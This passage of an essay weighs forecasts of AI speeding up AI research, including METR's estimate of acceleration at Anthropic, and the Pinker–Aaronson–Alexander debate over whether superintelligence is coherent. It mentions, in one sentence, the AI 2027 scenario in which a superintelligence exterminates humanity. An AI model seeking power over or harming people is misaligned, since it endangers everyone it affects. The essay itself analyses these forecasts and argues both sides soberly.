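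The estimates differ because FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments close to the size of the best models became more expensive. Which estimate is better therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can miss the most valuable ideas, which is a reason to take the lower estimate seriously.

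Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. They lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, their estimates wouldn't be affected, but if it changed over time, the assumption could badly distort the lower estimate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided this problem by asking how much a better model raises research productivity overall. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating, without extra people or chips, if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents was 9%. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would slightly more than triple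 research productivity each year, while a 15% gain would multiply it by seven. They stress that the data are poor and that the effect has been rising. They also add a condition that Good left out, which is that machines that design better machines cause an explosion only if the gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for this acceleration at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95%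 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

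If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic gains, so if training compute grows at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff reported informally. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

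But METR ruled out only *training* compute as the cause, and experiments use compute too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute to test their ideas. He assumes that the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling that rate then requires labour to become 7.4 times as productive if research compute stays fixed, but only 4.2 times as productive if research compute doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

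This seems a serious objection, though it rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. The formulas Cotra and Tadepalli use also set the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, so they assume an answer to the question those estimates left open. And Anthropic could improve its models twice as fast for years without meeting Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining pace.

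### AI 2027 and its revisions

The scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, shows how much a date can depend on the strength of this loop. Besides compute, the forecasters used the growing length of the software tasks that AI could complete, their own judgement of the gap between benchmarks and real work, and estimates of how much each generation of AI would speed up research. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

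Members of the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model in December 2025. It still uses effective compute and task length, but it treats coding, compute for experiments and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run) as separate inputs. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was several years later than the old model's, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI that could do only part of a researcher's job.

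Eleven months later, METR's findings suggested the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads them as putting progress several months ahead of the original scenario. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) The forecasters had moved their dates by years because of their views on how useful half-automated research is, and hardly at all because of chips.

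Analysts can measure the supply of chips much better, and it has grown far faster than Moore's law because companies keep buying more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. In its October 2026 analysis, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at the slower rate, growth in the total will eventually fall to match it. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

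### If software is the obstacle

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that if Pinker is right and software is the hard part, advanced AI could arrive suddenly. While researchers search for the right program, chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful. Once somebody finds the program, it can immediately run on all that hardware, in many copies or at high speed. If the cost of computing halves every two years and the program is found 20 years after hardware could first run it, a budget that would once have paid for one copy will pay for about a thousand.

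If hardware is the obstacle instead, the first human-level system will probably run slowly on one of the world's most expensive computers. It will get faster and cheaper only as chips do, which gives people some years to adjust. So someone who agrees with Pinker about software has a reason to expect advanced AI to arrive later but bring more abrupt change.

The argument works best if the missing software is a single discovery that researchers can make without much compute. Deep learning hasn't followed that pattern, because developers have found many of their methods by running large experiments. They also use new chips almost as soon as they can get them, so there is no big stock of idle chips that new software could use. A smaller version of the effect still exists because training a model takes far more compute than using it. Generating a token takes a language model about a third of the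 compute that training on one does, so the compute that trained Chinchilla could have produced about 4.2 trillion tokens of output. A developer who has just finished training a model therefore already has the hardware to run a great many copies of it.

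## Would greater intelligence solve problems by itself? Pinker's later argument and the replies

On the problem-solving reading of Pinker's remark, a company that could run thousands of copies of a brilliant machine might get less done than it hoped, because intelligence doesn't solve problems by itself. Pinker has argued for something close to this since at least 2018. His guesses about how good language models would become have held up much worse than this argument, and his critics tend to conflate the two.

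### From big networks to mechanisms

Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* was sceptical about AI catastrophe. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Steven Pinker*, Fridman asked him whether a larger, more richly connected network might come to understand things. Pinker answered that a network wouldn't gain structure or knowledge from "sheer size" alone, but added, "if it's suitably engineered, then why not?" He saw no reason in principle why silicon couldn't do what a brain does. But he thought the deep learning systems of the day, though good at picking up statistical patterns, didn't grasp who did what to whom, or what causes what.

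This repeats the 2008 remark, including the word "sheer", and here Pinker clearly means that compute isn't sufficient. Pinker had said that Elon Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the threat from AI. In Fridman's retelling, Musk answered that general AI, unlike the AI in a car, "literally has a million times more compute power". Musk also mentioned open-ended goals, but Pinker's remark is a good reply to the part about compute, and a better one than it was to Kurzweil.

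By 2022 Pinker was objecting less to the size of networks than to the idea of general intelligence. He wrote an essay on it, which the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson published with a reply of his own. As Aaronson (2022) presents it in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment."
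2. What counts as intelligent therefore depends on the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules, and it's certainly stupid if the team is trying to lose.
3. Anything intelligent is a mechanism, with a makeup that determines what it can and can't do.
4. No mechanism can deduce everything about the world from first principles. It has to observe and experiment, and that takes time.
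5. So there will be no all-purpose superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets."

He said much the same in the Harvard Gazette interview *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), where he called artificial general intelligence "incoherent". A month later, in a statement that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI ignore psychology, the history of technology and everything else "outside the theater of the imagination". He had made a similar point in 2008, when he said that picturing a future is not evidence for it.

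### What Pinker predicted about language models

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that with each new GPT model, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander dated the start of this to 2019, around GPT-2, and cited statements from 2022 and 2023.

The 2022 statement was about silly mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had found that OpenAI's GPT-3 failed simple questions, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected bigger models to get these right. Pinker wrote in his essay for Aaronson's blog, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought enormous training sets could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. Alexander points out that GPT-4 could do the sum, GPT-5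 could do harder ones, and an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

So Pinker guessed wrong, though he hedged. He had also said in advance that success wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence, so he hasn't changed his criteria. The improvement wasn't due to scale alone, because developers have since added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But Pinker had suggested a knowledge database and propositional reasoning as the missing mechanisms, and the improvement came mostly from training the same kind of network in new ways.

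The 2023 charge is less fair. Alexander quotes Pinker as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially". In the Harvard Gazette the sentence continues, "but it will improve." Pinker added that people would have to acknowledge that artificial minds are better at retrieving and digesting large amounts of information. He had also forecast better and better gadgets the year before, so he didn't expect progress to stop.

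Whether AI has improved exponentially since then depends on the unit. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, but linear growth on one scale can be exponential on another. In 2022, Pinker objected to Aaronson's comparison between AI and the early spread of COVID. Officials can count infections, but intelligence has no such unit, so Pinker's doubts about the concept also make his own prediction hard to judge.

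Later models have undermined Pinker's explanation of one ChatGPT failure. ChatGPT couldn't tell him whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. He told the Harvard Gazette that this was because no text in its training data stated explicitly that people live for continuous stretches. If that were the reason, such failures should have persisted, since people rarely write down what everybody knows, but language models now answer questions like this easily. Pinker had opened his psychology course for 25 years by showing that AI lacked common sense, and he admitted he had been "terrified" that ChatGPT would make that part of the lecture obsolete.

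Pinker changed his mind about some things quickly. In June 2022 he noted that nobody was using GPT-3 to write legal briefs, except as a stunt, and blamed its inability to represent intentions. By February 2023 he was suggesting that a language model might draft wills and divorce agreements. His safest prediction is that we "probably always will have" devices that beat people at some challenges and not others. It has held so far, but it would still hold if a machine beat people at everything except one trivial task.

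### Is general intelligence an incoherent idea?

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate and offered written arguments instead. In the first, which repeats his case from 2022, he says that his opponents treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to an AI with "perfect omniscience", whereas any real system is good at some problems and not others.

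Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass people. This argument doesn't require any model to be omniscient. He accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but sees "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point". This seems right, since Pinker's claim that every mechanism has limits gives no reason to expect them near the human level. But the lack of such a reason doesn't prove that the limits are much higher.

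Alexander also argues that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Among AI models, he says, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

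Pinker had already compared *g* to horsepower in the exchange with Aaronson, saying that horsepower is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves. That's true, but someone who doesn't know how an engine works can still use horsepower to guess which car will win a race, and Alexander's argument only requires *g* to be predictive in the same way.

But his evidence from AI is weaker than it looks. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 mostly shows that many abilities improved over the same years. Phone cameras and phone screens also improved together, and nobody thinks that one underlying quality explains both. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute is more informative. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and beat it on most exam subjects, but did worse on a few. Both men could accept this pattern of broad improvement with exceptions.

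The essayist Mike Brock (2026) sides with Pinker on the concept of intelligence. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, he says that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and notes that two researchers collected about 70 expert definitions, no two of which quite agreed. But people can forecast capability without treating intelligence as a quantity. If each new model does better than the last at nearly every task people give it, models may pass human performance on one task after another, even if the tasks share no common scale.

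Aaronson made a similar point in the comments under the 2022 exchange. He imagined that every AI kept to a fairly narrow goal, such as proving one theorem or writing one popular science book, but that for any such goal it beat the best humans. People would then face a new situation, he argued, whether or not anyone called the systems gadgets. In the same thread, the computer scientist Boaz Barak offered a testable definition: a system that would be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with remote jobs.

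Pinker's comparison with a "general machine" is also odd, because computers are general machines. The same laptop can play chess and do the payroll. Learning systems also acquire much of what they need from data, which weakens the reply Pinker could make that somebody has to write a separate program for each job. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the physicist David Deutsch objected that a thinker, unlike an algorithm, may set out to solve one problem and end up doing something else. Pinker agreed and said he had meant a mechanism or a computer program, but such a program isn't tied to one problem. Andrew Gauthier, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, made a similar objection to the basketball example. He argued that a strategy may suit only one set of rules, but the same player can come up with strategies for both sets.

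Pinker doesn't always hold to his own view. He told Fridman that it made no sense to imagine an AI smart enough to cure cancer but "so idiotic" that it misunderstood what people meant by a cure. He also thought that if we're smart enough to build machines that make beds and put away dishes, we're smart enough to work out how to share the savings with the workers they replace. Both inferences assume that ability at one kind of problem carries over to very different kinds. If it doesn't, an AI could be superb at cancer research but very bad at understanding instructions, and engineers who can build household robots might not know how to use taxes to share the savings.

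Pinker (2026) answered Alexander at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He begins with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty before it exterminates humanity. His subjects include intelligence, consciousness and altruism. He seems to have kept his position on intelligence. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, gives Pinker a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir". Pinker had already mocked the idea of intelligence as an "all-powerful elixir" in 2022.

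### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. With the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. If brains are a kind of computer, a computer could do this by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Add sped-up copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, and thousands of them working together would soon do most of the important thinking on Earth. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way, and he allowed that it might take millennia. He wanted to show that superintelligence is a coherent idea, so whether it can be built is a question for engineers.

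This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, and it is hard for Pinker to reject because he had told Fridman that a silicon system could in principle do whatever a brain can.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein," since Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and proposed a world government as the solution to the threat of nuclear war. Pinker argued that speeding Einstein up would only produce such views sooner. But Aaronson hadn't claimed that his machine would be right about everything, and a machine could find general relativity in a few days and still be wrong about politics.

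Pinker also replied that a thousandfold gain in speed would hardly matter, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory takes 100 bits to write down, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible theories, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster would still need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. In any fixed amount of time, the faster computer can cover theories only about 10 bits longer, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand.

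The arithmetic is sound, and it's Pinker's best defence of the pixie-dust remark. It shows that speed is nearly useless to somebody who searches blindly, but Einstein didn't search blindly. Aaronson called this reply a "switcheroo", because the example starts with a mind that already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, and only then speeds it up. Pinker also wrote that progress depends on the quality of the intelligence and not just its speed. Alexander can use this point against him, since he expects quality to keep rising too.

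Davis raised a better doubt in the comments. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin, but who thought a thousand times faster. This scientist would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers, even though he might have scored as well as Einstein on an IQ test. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein would have produced the papers of 1905 within a day, but he didn't think anyone could be confident about how much more would have followed. Aaronson thought it would be "a radical, non-obvious position" to say that Einstein would have added little in a thousand years at his peak. Nobody can run the experiment, but Davis gives a reason to doubt that discoveries would grow in proportion to thinking time.

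### When the world sets the pace

Pinker's most durable argument is about evidence. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials yield data at a rate that the world sets, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for a similar problem, and it shows how strong the effect can be. If thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and the rest is waiting for results, then thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of:

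1 / ((1 − p) + p/1000)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

Even if waiting takes up only 1% of the time, it costs the project more than nine-tenths of the possible gain.

Mathematics belongs at the bottom of the table because mathematicians can settle a question without measuring anything. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In 2022, Aaronson expected to learn by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original proofs.

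These results fit Pinker's point about experiments, since they required none. They fit less well with his point about exponential searches. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length, so no computer could have found a proof of millions of lines by trying every one. The machine must have been good at choosing which steps to try. That skill depends on the quality of its thinking rather than its speed, and Pinker has no argument that machines can't keep getting better at it.

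Medicine is near the other end. If doctors need to know whether patients are alive five years after a treatment, the trial takes at least five years, however clever its designers are. But intelligence can reduce the number of trials. Suppose one candidate drug in ten works, and a company tests them one after another. On average, it will need ten trials to find one that works. If a better scientist, human or machine, picks candidates that work half the time, the company will need an average of two. The search is then five times faster, although each trial takes just as long. Pinker allows for this when he says that strokes of genius can speed up discovery, so his cap on the pace of science depends partly on how good the scientists are.

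The history of relativity shows both effects. Mateus Araújo, commenting on Aaronson's post, argued that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years before Einstein did. He thought general relativity could have come 53 years early, because the extra mathematics required no experiments. These estimates may be too high, since some of the measurements that made physicists take relativity seriously came after 1862. Even if someone had written down general relativity that year, astronomers would still have had to test it, as they did by measuring the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse.

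The need for evidence also limits human scientists, so it is no reason to think machines can't surpass them. It implies that a superintelligence would take time to cure cancer, and much less time to prove theorems.

Other problems depend on getting people to agree. Pinker brought up Einstein's call for a world government to show that a genius can be foolish outside his own field. One of Aaronson's readers replied that Einstein may have been right about what would prevent nuclear war in the long run, and hadn't claimed to know how to bring it about. If so, the example supports the problem-solving reading better than it supports Pinker's point. A machine could draft a treaty that left every country better off, but governments would still have to sign it, though a machine that was also a brilliant negotiator might persuade more of them to.

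Pinker still thinks AI could do a lot of good. He told Fridman that about 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and that self-driving cars could bring the number close to zero.
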